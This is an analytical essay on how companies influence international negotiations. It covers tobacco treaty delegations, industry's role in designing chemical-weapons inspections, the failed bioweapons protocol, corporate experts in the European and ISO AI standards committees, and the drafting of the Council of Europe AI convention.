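Under the second Trump administration, USTR has again opposed foreign digital regulation. Public Citizen's *New FOIA Disclosure Reveals Cozy Relationship Between Big Tech and Trump's Trade* describes more than 200 pages of emails from the administration's first two months, which the consumer group obtained through a lawsuit. A technology trade association asked USTR to put an issue on the agenda for a visit by South Korean ministers and to report back on any discussion of digital matters. A USTR official moved up a meeting with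 Amazon to hold it before she left for South Korea. USTR staff also asked industry groups for position papers to use against foreign digital rules.

Public Citizen concludes that technology companies are effectively driving the administration's trade policy. The emails are good evidence that officials and companies cooperated closely, and that officials asked companies for material as well as receiving it. They are weaker evidence that companies set the policy, since an administration that already opposed foreign digital rules would also want arguments from them. The emails also come from outside the ITACs, whose communications are confidential. Removing a company from its committee would not stop this kind of contact.

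The administration has also restored source code rules to trade agreements. Its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition for doing business there. The agreement places no matching duty on the United States. American policy in 2026 is thus much closer to what technology companies wanted before 2023. The government selected the new members of ITAC 6, who advise it, partly for their ability to advance its trade programme.

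## When industry was kept out, and when its technical help was sought

Climate, food and trade negotiators mostly assume that business will take part. Business had a wider range of roles in three other negotiations. Health campaigners wanted to keep tobacco companies out of the tobacco treaty talks. The governments that banned chemical weapons had chemical companies help design the inspections of the companies' own factories. In later talks on biological weapons inspections, drug companies objected to part of the plan, and in 2001 the United States rejected the whole draft.

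### The tobacco negotiations, 2000–2003

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) commits its 183 parties to measures such as health warnings, smoke-free laws and limits on advertising. Governments negotiated it in six sessions between October 2000 and February 2003, and it entered into force in 2005.

The big tobacco companies would have preferred no treaty at all. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, analysed 1,366 industry documents that American lawsuits had made public. The companies questioned whether the WHO had the authority to negotiate the treaty, promoted voluntary codes instead, and asked for impact assessments partly because these would take time. They also encouraged governments to involve economic and trade ministries, which they expected to be friendlier than health ministries.

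Campaigners often cite the WHO's tobacco treaty as a precedent for shutting an industry out. Oliveira Soares and Paranhos (2026), in *Shaping the rules*, write that the negotiations excluded the tobacco industry's representatives because of their conflict of interest. This is partly true, since most governments left tobacco companies off their delegations. British American Tobacco complained at the time that this was unfair. Before the first session, however, the WHO held a two-day public hearing at which 144 organisations spoke.

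China, by contrast, included executives from China National Tobacco Corporation on its delegation from 2001, and some sat beside the delegation's leader. The company is a state monopoly that makes nearly all of the country's cigarettes. *How China became addicted to its tobacco monopoly*, an investigation by the health news organisation The Examination, draws on a book the company published in 2006 about its own lobbying. The company sent the government 128 recommendations, and the government adopted 51 of them in its negotiating position. The final treaty reflects at least two of them. It omits earlier language restricting some outdoor smoking, and it doesn't require companies to disclose their advertising spending to the public.

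Few records distinguish so clearly between a company's presence at negotiations, its influence on its government's position and its effect on the agreed text. The company was present, and its government took up 51 of its requests (40%), but only two (less than 2%) can be traced to the agreed text. The figure of 51 may be too high because it comes from the company's account of its own success, while two is a minimum. Other governments may have wanted the same two changes.

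The company had another chance to influence the text after the talks ended, when its staff helped check the Chinese translation. They made dozens of changes. The English text says that each party "shall" ban smoking in indoor public places, but the Chinese uses a word closer to "should". An investigator who compared only the English drafts would miss this, even though the Chinese version is one of six equally authentic in law.

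Japan's government had a direct financial stake in the result. The law required it to own two-thirds of Japan Tobacco's shares until 2002 and half after that. Its delegation grew from 7 people to 20, the largest at the final session. By then the finance ministry, which has influence over the company, had as many people on the delegation as the health ministry. *Health treaty dilution* (Assunta and Chapman, 2006) compared the treaty's first draft, Japan Tobacco's requests at the public hearing, the government's proposals and the final text.

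| Clause | First draft | Japan Tobacco | Japan's government | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Light" and "mild" on packets | Ban | No ban | Appropriate measures so that the terms don't suggest less harm | No misleading labels, which may include these terms |
| Picture in health warning | Required | – | Optional | Optional |
| Advertising to adults | Strict restrictions | No total ban | Appropriate restrictions | Comprehensive ban or restrictions |
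| Vending machines | None where minors can reach them | No ban | Appropriate measures under domestic law | Not accessible to minors |

Assunta and Chapman conclude that Japan seriously weakened the treaty by successfully arguing for optional language. The first two rows of the table support this conclusion, but the advertising clause fits it less well. The treaty requires a comprehensive advertising ban and allows restrictions instead only where a country's constitution rules out a ban. This is stricter than the first draft and the opposite of what Japan Tobacco wanted.

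It is also hard to separate the company's influence from the interests of its owner, a government that earned dividends and taxes from cigarettes and would have needed little persuading. Japan was also one of several countries, including the United States, Germany, Russia, India and China, that called for a broad treaty in 2000. The need for consensus gave each of them strong leverage.

### Article 5.3 and the rules on delegations

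Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments, as far as their national law allows, to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". It does not mention delegations, and it could not have applied to the talks that produced the treaty.

The rules on delegations are in guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008. WHO FCTC's *Conduct of business and procedural matters* (2025) sets out the two main ones. Under Recommendation 4.9, governments should not nominate anyone who works for the tobacco industry or for a body that furthers its interests. Recommendation 8.3, which is also worded as "should", extends this to state-owned tobacco companies.

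Attempts to tighten the rules have had limited success. The treaty's conferences once barred government delegates with direct ties to the industry, but in 2016 the parties could not agree on whether to screen delegates or make them sign declarations of interest, according to WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018). As a compromise, that document proposed that declarations at the next conference be voluntary for government delegates and compulsory for non-governmental organisations.

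The rule that the parties adopted in 2018 requires each government to indicate, when it names its delegates, that it has observed Article 5.3 and "has been mindful of" the two recommendations (Corporate Accountability, *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco*, 2021). It may use a declaration form or any other format that suits its procedures. Corporate Accountability, which campaigns against the industry's involvement, calls the measures a powerful safeguard, but a government can be mindful of a recommendation without following it.

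The 2018 rule still applies. WHO FCTC's *Eleventh Session of the Conference of the Parties* (2025) lists the 14 decisions that the eleventh conference adopted in Geneva in November 2025, and none has a title concerning delegations or Article 5.3. PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability* (2025) reports that Ecuador led a declaration on transparency by several countries in the Americas, as it had at earlier conferences. Such a declaration doesn't bind the other parties.

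### Tobacco interests since the treaty

Many governments keep the tobacco industry off their delegations. The *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, published in 2014, found that most of the seven Southeast Asian governments it covered did so. The conference also turns away outsiders. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* reports that Brazilian tobacco groups travelled to Geneva in 2025 with a party of parliamentarians but could not get into the sessions.

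China has not followed Recommendation 8.3. The Examination reports that executives of China's tobacco monopoly joined the national delegation at every follow-up meeting up to 2021. The delegation list may not always make the industry's role obvious. In 2018 the delegation included representatives of an interministerial group on the treaty, and the Global Tobacco Index reports that tobacco representatives helped choose the group's members.

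Tobacco interests can also prevail without a company employee on the delegation. Before the conference in Panama in February 2024, the Philippine health department supported a plan for a group of health experts to help write guidance on the contents and emissions of tobacco products. The agriculture department and a presidential office objected. The Examination's *How industry capture of Filipino officials helped deadlock global tobacco control negotiations* (2025) describes documents from a Philippine Senate inquiry that give their reasons, including possible harm to tobacco growers and the industry. In Panama, the delegation proposed making the experts answer to a smaller group of countries. The Philippines, Jordan, Malawi, Zimbabwe, Guatemala and others then blocked consensus, and the conference postponed the decision.

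These documents show who won the argument inside the government. They are weaker evidence that a company caused that outcome, because a country that grows tobacco and exports tens of billions of cigarettes a year has its own reasons to protect the trade. The delegation also has defenders. Manila Bulletin's *PH team to WHO confab lauded for collaborative approach* quotes an email from another participant praising the team's collaborative spirit.

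The next Philippine delegation, in 2025, had 23 members, including two former senior officials of the National Tobacco Administration (Cruz 2025, *‘Tobacco industry-friendly’ officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference*). People who monitor the treaty described the two as friendly to the industry. But the tobacco administration is a government agency, so their former jobs alone don't make them industry-origin officials. The delegation behaved better than its critics had feared. According to VERA Files' *Solid North lawmakers press PH delegation to COP11 to reject tobacco control*, lawmakers made a late attempt to turn the delegation against new measures but apparently failed, and the delegation avoided a repeat of the controversy in Panama.

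Companies without seats can still influence the negotiated text. In a 2018 email that The Examination found among court records, an executive of the e-cigarette maker Juul told colleagues that the big tobacco firms had friends among the delegates of smaller developing countries, who passed the firms documents and proposed their wording. The executive was describing competitors and did not identify a specific clause, but he had little reason to mislead his colleagues.

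At the 2025 conference, the parties again failed to agree on new nicotine products and postponed the subject to 2027. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, quotes a health campaigner who called the composition of delegations "a bit out of control". Delay benefits companies already selling these products. But governments also disagree about whether e-cigarettes help smokers to quit, and that alone could have caused the deadlock.

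### How chemical companies helped to design inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Checking that countries obey it means inspecting ordinary factories, because many industrial chemicals also have a military use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas.

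American companies worried most about losing trade secrets, and also about legal liability, trade restrictions and cost, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. An inspector who can see enough of a plant to rule out weapons may also see how the company makes its products. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, concluded in 1993 that some trade-off between verification and secrecy was unavoidable, but that companies could reduce the risk to their secrets by preparing in advance.

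Governments used trial inspections to find out how bad the trade-off was. In a trial, a team inspects a working plant under the draft rules, as if the convention were already in force. The team checks what the rules require, and the plant's managers note what it could have learned about their business. The government can then report the problems to the other negotiators and propose changes. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that drafted the convention, lists two Australian papers from February 1992, one on a trial inspection and the other on a survey of the country's chemical industry.

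Besides opening their sites, chemical companies helped draft the procedures for reporting and inspection and the protections for business secrets, and ran their own tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, said "we helped write the provisions". It was trying to reassure senators who had yet to approve the treaty, so it had a reason to stress its role.

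The convention lets inspectors make routine visits to plants that handle listed chemicals, and any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. In return, under "managed access", a site's staff may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, or have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The country must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements, and a separate annex governs how the inspectorate handles confidential information.

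Governments with something to hide could evidently also use the protections that industry needed. Pugwash's *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (1998) records specialists at the meeting noting that the inspectorate's confidentiality rules were meant mainly to protect chemical companies, and never to perpetuate secrecy about chemical weapons.

Companies had several reasons to accept such intrusive checks. They did not sell chemical weapons, so the ban took away no legitimate product. Reports in the 1980s that Western firms had supplied Iraqi and Libyan weapons programmes had also embarrassed the industry. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, so American exporters had a reason to want the United States to join. In a later statement, the International Council of Chemical Associations asked for rules that apply everywhere, protect business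 secrets and keep competition fair, much of which a universal treaty with tested inspection procedures offers.

Businesses did not all agree on the treaty. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of a 1997 hearing, shows that the chairman opened by attacking the treaty's "destructive effects" on American companies and warning of industrial espionage. However, the Federation of American Scientists counted about 140 companies most likely to face routine inspections and detailed reporting, and many of them belonged to the association that supported ratification.

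Industry's help explains the details of the inspections better than it explains the treaty itself. The Soviet Union's acceptance of on-site inspection in 1987 and the end of the Cold War made agreement possible. Defence ministries also wanted managed access, to protect military secrets, so chemical companies weren't solely responsible for that provision. If a company reported a problem in a trial and a later draft fixed it the way the company had suggested, that would be much better evidence of industry's influence.

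### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol, or additional treaty, to create one. The draft provided for annual declarations by facilities that could serve either peaceful or military purposes, investigations of suspected violations, and visits to declared sites that were not under suspicion.

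The American drug companies' association supported declarations and investigations, and worked with the US government and others on the protocol. It mainly objected to visits without an accusation, which it thought would put trade secrets at risk for too little benefit. It also wanted managed access. Drug companies have particular reason to worry about samples, because a trace of a microbe may be enough to grow a production strain that took years to develop.

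On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other governments that the United States could not support the draft protocol. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger) describes how the talks then broke down. The protocol needed consensus among the 56 participating countries, so one country's refusal could block it.

Some observers blamed the drug industry for the withdrawal. BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001) reported that companies' fear of industrial espionage had prompted it. Mahley gave this view some support when he said the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". But he denied that lobbying by drug companies had driven the decision, according to USINFO (2001), a US government news service. His denial is weak evidence, since he would probably have said the same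 in either case.

The government's other reasons are more informative. NTI, an organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, reports that an internal review had identified 37 serious problems in the draft. Officials concluded that the protocol would expose research on defences against biological weapons and still fail to stop a determined cheat. Cheating is harder to detect with biological weapons than with chemical ones. Inspectors can compare the tonnes of a chemical that enter and leave a plant, but a small culture of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, in the same equipment used to make vaccines. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), Mahley later said that one American concern had been that many people saw the chemical treaty as a model for the protocol.

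Trade secrets therefore seem to have been one reason, but not a sufficient one. Other participating governments, several of which also had large drug industries, thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance. The new Bush administration was also sceptical of multilateral agreements in general, and had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change a few months earlier.

Industry may have had more effect earlier in the talks. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan outlet, a German official told the Washington Post that lobbying by chemical and drug companies had already weakened the inspection rules. If he was right, the companies could have contributed to the protocol's failure even if Mahley's denial was accurate, because the United States then rejected the protocol partly on the grounds that the inspections would not catch cheats. The records of the 2001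 review might show how much weight officials gave to each objection.

After the talks collapsed, drug industry experts were willing to help with inspections. CSIS, a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections of facilities like their own. It hoped they could play the part chemical companies had played in the earlier treaty.

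### What each industry stood to lose

The three industries had different stakes in an agreement. The tobacco treaty was meant to reduce sales of the companies' main product, so better information about cigarettes could not bring them to accept that aim. Chemical companies could accept the purpose of their treaty and negotiate over the procedure. Both cases fit Durkee's hypothesis that business input does the most good where commercial and public interests coincide.

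The biological weapons talks complicate this explanation. Drug companies had no commercial interest in biological weapons either, but they still resisted part of the inspection system. An industry can share a treaty's aim but object to the burden of compliance, so the two are worth assessing separately. Trial inspections help assess the burden by replacing a company's general warning about trade secrets with a list of what inspectors actually saw. The explanation is plausible but untested, because it rests on only three negotiations, which also differed in their technology and politics.

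Keeping companies off delegations also had less effect than its supporters tend to claim. It kept private tobacco firms out, but it did not remove the interests of governments that owned cigarette makers or depended on tobacco growers. A chemical company could host a trial inspection and comment on the draft rules without joining a delegation. Governments can therefore get at least some of the technical help they need without letting companies into the negotiating room.

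## Company experts in the national teams that write AI standards

In the committees that write AI standards, company employees usually take part in negotiations as members of a national team, which may include nobody from their government. Many of these employees also draft the text.

### How a country takes part in an ISO/IEC committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. In July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 in preparation, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

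The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies. Some are public agencies, while others, including the American and British ones, are private organisations. A body that wants to take part in SC 42 registers as a participating member, which obliges it to vote. It also runs a national "mirror committee" of interested people, who usually join through an employer and often pay a fee. Luxembourg's mirror committee has 28 delegates and follows both SC 42 and the European committee on AI.

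The national body nominates experts to the working groups that draft each standard. These experts speak for themselves, not for their country. When a draft goes to a ballot, the mirror committee agrees the country's position and the national body casts one vote. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The national body also sends a delegation to SC 42's plenary meetings. A company employee on that delegation is a business delegate, even if no government appointed them.

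Many of the experts are company employees, partly because the work is unpaid and an employer has to cover their time and travel, sometimes for years. A firm that sells AI has a commercial reason to do so. CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, pointed out that companies make up most of the membership of national standards bodies.

Each country has one vote, but a multinational can join the mirror committee in every country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an anonymous expert who watched people from seven countries make much the same point in a meeting, then realised that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the European work for a consumer organisation, said she had seen experts from different countries defend each other's comments when they worked for the same company. A chair who looks for agreement across countries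 could mistake one company's preference for consensus.

### Government delegations at the UN telecommunication agency

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is closer to a treaty conference. Its members are governments, which choose their own delegations and can put company staff on them. Companies can also pay to join its standards work in their own name and submit drafts, but only governments can approve a standard that has policy or regulatory implications.

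In 2019 the Financial Times obtained documents showing that Chinese companies were proposing surveillance standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* named ZTE, Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom, and reported that the proposals covered facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. According to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019), the standards would let different companies' surveillance equipment work together. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* attributed the choice of the ITU partly to the heavy involvement of European and North American firms in the main private standards bodies.

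The articles describe only proposals, although their headlines say that the companies were "shaping" or "drafting" UN standards. They don't identify any wording that governments adopted, or what China's government wanted before the companies acted. A state-owned company's proposal may also have been the government's idea. The case therefore shows what companies asked for, but not that they changed China's position or an ITU text.

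### How a voluntary standard becomes law in effect

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Many of the requirements are general. For example, a provider must reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level, which the Act does not define. EU lawmakers left such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

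The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI standards. These are two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. Its working groups draft a text, and the national bodies put it out for public comment and then vote on it. The Commission checks the resulting standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

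The standard gains legal force when its reference is published. Under Article 40 of the Act, which the European Commission restated in its request, a high-risk system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to show that the system does not comply.

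A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but it then loses the European presumption that it complies. The standard matters more because companies may assess most high-risk systems themselves, without an outside inspector. A Codex standard gives a government a similar advantage in a trade dispute, while the European presumption directly protects the company that makes the product.

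The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, but the people who write them work under private rules, and the public cannot see the minutes or the list of members.

### Who sits on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the membership of JTC 21. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved, and added others named in colleagues' posts and a few from conference biographies. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, or 55% combined. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society.

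More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, usually one person per firm. The large American firms sent more. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, as did Huawei.

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the members of three national mirror committees that publish their lists, so those figures don't depend on who chooses to mention their role on LinkedIn.

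| Committee | People counted | From business | From civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| European committee (JTC 21) | 143 identified | 55%, or 38% without consultancies | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people (58%) | Not given |

The European count is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the business share could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 people missing from the count were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online, but consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise it.

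In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a survey of JTC 21 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. In the same reply, the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority overall and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work.

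The two results may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. If seven of the 24 consultants in the first count had called themselves independent, its business majority would have become a minority. The committee's membership may also have changed, or companies may have been less likely to answer the survey. The Commission gave neither a response rate nor exact shares, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

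The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC set out their confidentiality rules and said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, but did not discuss the counts. The Commission said that the list on the internal platform gives each expert's national body but not their employer. Even with full access, an investigator would have to look up the employers and would not learn which clients the consultants were working for.

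The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration but encouraged the European Commission to press standards bodies to be more open about their procedures (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

Membership figures are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed, so this does not give Microsoft three votes. But the head usually has considerable influence on the discussion that produces that position, and can choose how firmly to defend it.

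### A company-backed text and the standard that replaced it

The best-documented dispute concerns quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the rules. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have such procedures. SC 42 already had a standard in this area, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard became JTC 21's editor for the European work on quality management.

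An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international standard for Article 17. Companies had reason to want this because they could then use one set of procedures in Europe and elsewhere. ISO's agreement with CEN also favours reuse. Smith writes in *AI regulation, standards and reality* that the two organisations avoid writing parallel texts, and that ISO takes the lead when specialists already agree on the approach.

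Opponents in JTC 21 argued that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act because it deals with how an organisation is run, while the Act regulates products. The two also use the word "risk" differently. In the standard it means risk to the organisation, which a company may weigh against opportunity and profit, whereas in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could follow the standard's definition and still accept a serious risk to job applicants because the software was profitable.

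The argument held up work on the European standard for more than a year. The committee eventually agreed to start a new text and go through it line by line, using international wording where it fitted the Act. The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17.

CEN and CENELEC put the new draft, EN 18286, out for public comment in late 2025. By then they were so far behind schedule that they changed their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that a standard could skip the final vote if the vote at the comment stage was positive, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the same package called for small drafting groups of experts who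 were already active. Such changes save time but give latecomers less chance to alter a text, and people without an employer paying for their work are more likely to join late.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision citing it in the Official Journal followed on 14 October.

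The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to satisfy Article 17 lost, even though one of them employed the editor. The Commission's power to refuse a standard probably mattered a great deal, because a text it would not cite was of little use. The companies may have done better on individual clauses, since the line-by-line method let the committee keep parts of the international text. Testing that would require comparing the two standards and the dated drafts between them, but the drafts are confidential. The account of the companies' push also rests largely on one anonymous expert, and no published record shows which national bodies supported that push.

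Other European drafts also draw on ISO texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Seven of the ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies. An editor is supposed to record what the group agrees, so this doesn't prove that companies dictated the contents. But nobody in SC 42 had challenged the unsuitable definition of risk until people in JTC 21 read it with a law in mind, which suggests that a company-dominated committee can settle an important question without anyone objecting.

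### Where the European standards stand in late 2026

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and by early December 2026 it had cited one, EN 18286. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The presumption does not cover risk management, data quality, human oversight or the Act's other technical requirements. In July, JTC 21 had drafted standards on these subjects but had not published them.

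The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the regulation lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons for the postponement. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

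Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had slowed JTC 21 on purpose to keep the work at ISO, but they offered no documents to support this. A year-long argument over the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 did contribute to the delay, and companies gained time before the rules applied to them. However, people who sincerely thought the standard was good enough would have argued just as long.

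The draft on risk management shows how much a standard can leave to companies. CEN and CENELEC sent it to their members for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). *AI Risk Management*, a summary by the German standards body DIN, says that the draft is not meant for managing risks to organisations, so here too the committee has moved away from ISO's definition. But the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act left that judgement to the standard, and the draft leaves it to companies. This need not be the result of lobbying, since one level could hardly suit both a hiring tool and a power grid, but it would still suit a company that prefers to set its own limits.

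### Company knowledge and the price of taking part

The Commission defends the use of company experts with a version of the information account. It argues that turning a legal duty into a technical specification requires people who build the systems, and that companies will be the standard's main users. A developer knows what a system can record about its own operation, how much storage the records need and which tests give consistent results when repeated.

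The Commission also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would bar AI providers from JTC 21. That is a good argument against the rule, but a weaker one against disclosure, which Corporate Europe Observatory had also requested, because a consultant who names a client can stay on the committee.

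The case for company expertise is weaker when the question is not mainly technical, as with warning labels at Codex or how much bias to tolerate in a system that screens job applicants. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to prescribe a process rather than an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company could complete every required step for reducing bias and still sell a discriminatory product.

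Lawyers, equality bodies and others who could speak to such questions face high costs. They may have to pay a national body's membership fee and usually cover their own travel. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. EU law gives four organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment the right to take part in European standards work, but not to vote. ETUC (2026), which represents workers, said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. It could influence votes through the national bodies, but it does not have 34 experts to send to them. It can also issue a formal opinion on a draft, but it described these opinions as nice to have, with "limited teeth".

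The EU pays part of these costs. It gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for standards work on all subjects, which would be less than €11,000 each if divided among 34 national bodies. The consumer organisation ANEC receives €1.37 million. A separate programme, StandICT, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards, or roughly €8,000 per person. Such sums may cover travel to meetings, but not a specialist's salary for the several years it takes to write a standard. The four organisations also have no automatic right to attend ISO/IEC meetings, where some of the European texts originate.

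Even so, the groups without votes have gained some influence. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on quality and risk management. ETUC leads a task group on widening participation, and ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, but doesn't identify any clause that ANEC changed.

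In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw propose that the Commission preside over "common specifications" for digital products that cause serious political disagreement, instead of leaving those standards to these committees. The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt such specifications. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that fell short of the Act.

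## Companies in AI treaty talks, summits and US–China talks

Company employees help write AI standards as members of national teams. But when governments negotiate directly about AI, companies have usually had looser roles, as observers, speakers at a ministers' meeting or guests on a president's trip. Delegation lists are therefore less useful for studying these talks than a dated record of what each company asked for.

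### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up the first international treaty on AI. Its members negotiated the text with observer states including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. They adopted it on 17 May 2024, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group that followed the talks as an observer.

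The Council of Europe's committee on AI finished its draft treaty at a session in March 2024. The session's *List of Participants* (Council of Europe, 2024) does not identify anyone on a state's delegation as an employee of a private company. The seven American delegates came from the State Department, the Justice Department and the White House. Belgium and Spain each brought a law professor.

Italy is a borderline case because one of its two delegates was the chief executive of Infrastrutture e Telecomunicazioni per l'Italia, a state-owned company that builds broadband networks. He also appears on the Council of Europe's list for January 2023. He counts as a business delegate under Klöck and Castro's rule for state-owned enterprises but not under Böhmelt's. His company had much less at stake than one that sells AI models.

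Several entries in the 2024 list give no employer, including those for two Argentine lawyers and a Maltese delegate with no job title. An earlier list can sometimes fill such a gap. For example, the 2024 list describes Georgia's representative only as "Head of Delegation", but the 2023 list gives his post at a government agency.

Businesses attended as observers instead. In March 2024, IBM and Telefónica sent one person each, and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and the European telecoms operators' association sent two each. CAIDP sent six, as many as those four combined. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple could also have attended as partner companies of the Council of Europe, but sent nobody.

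### Closed drafting and the clause on private companies

For much of the negotiation, observers could not watch governments draft. ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how this happened. In September 2022 the United States, supported by Canada and the UK, proposed a drafting group made up only of states that might join the convention. The committee did not formally approve the proposal, but the minutes presented it as approved. When observers objected in January 2023, Slovenia and Austria showed some sympathy. The UK and the EU then suggested keeping the closed group, and the other governments agreed.

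The American motive is less certain. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said the United States had put pressure on the secretariat. CAIDP later blamed non-member states for excluding NGOs, but according to ICC, European governments were just as responsible. ICC had attended the talks and also lost access, so it had no obvious reason to shift the blame.

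In July 2023 a group of civil society organisations protested that governments had shut them out of informal as well as formal drafting meetings, in a statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group. The closed group excluded companies too, but observers were to receive each section before the next full meeting and could comment in writing. ICC planned to share the draft with its member companies. A company could therefore read the draft and take its concerns to its own government, much as a cleared adviser does, but without the duty of secrecy.

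The main dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* described an American-led push to leave them out. That position suited American AI developers. But the US government also had its own reason to avoid a treaty duty to regulate companies, because it had no general federal law on AI and would probably have needed new legislation to comply.

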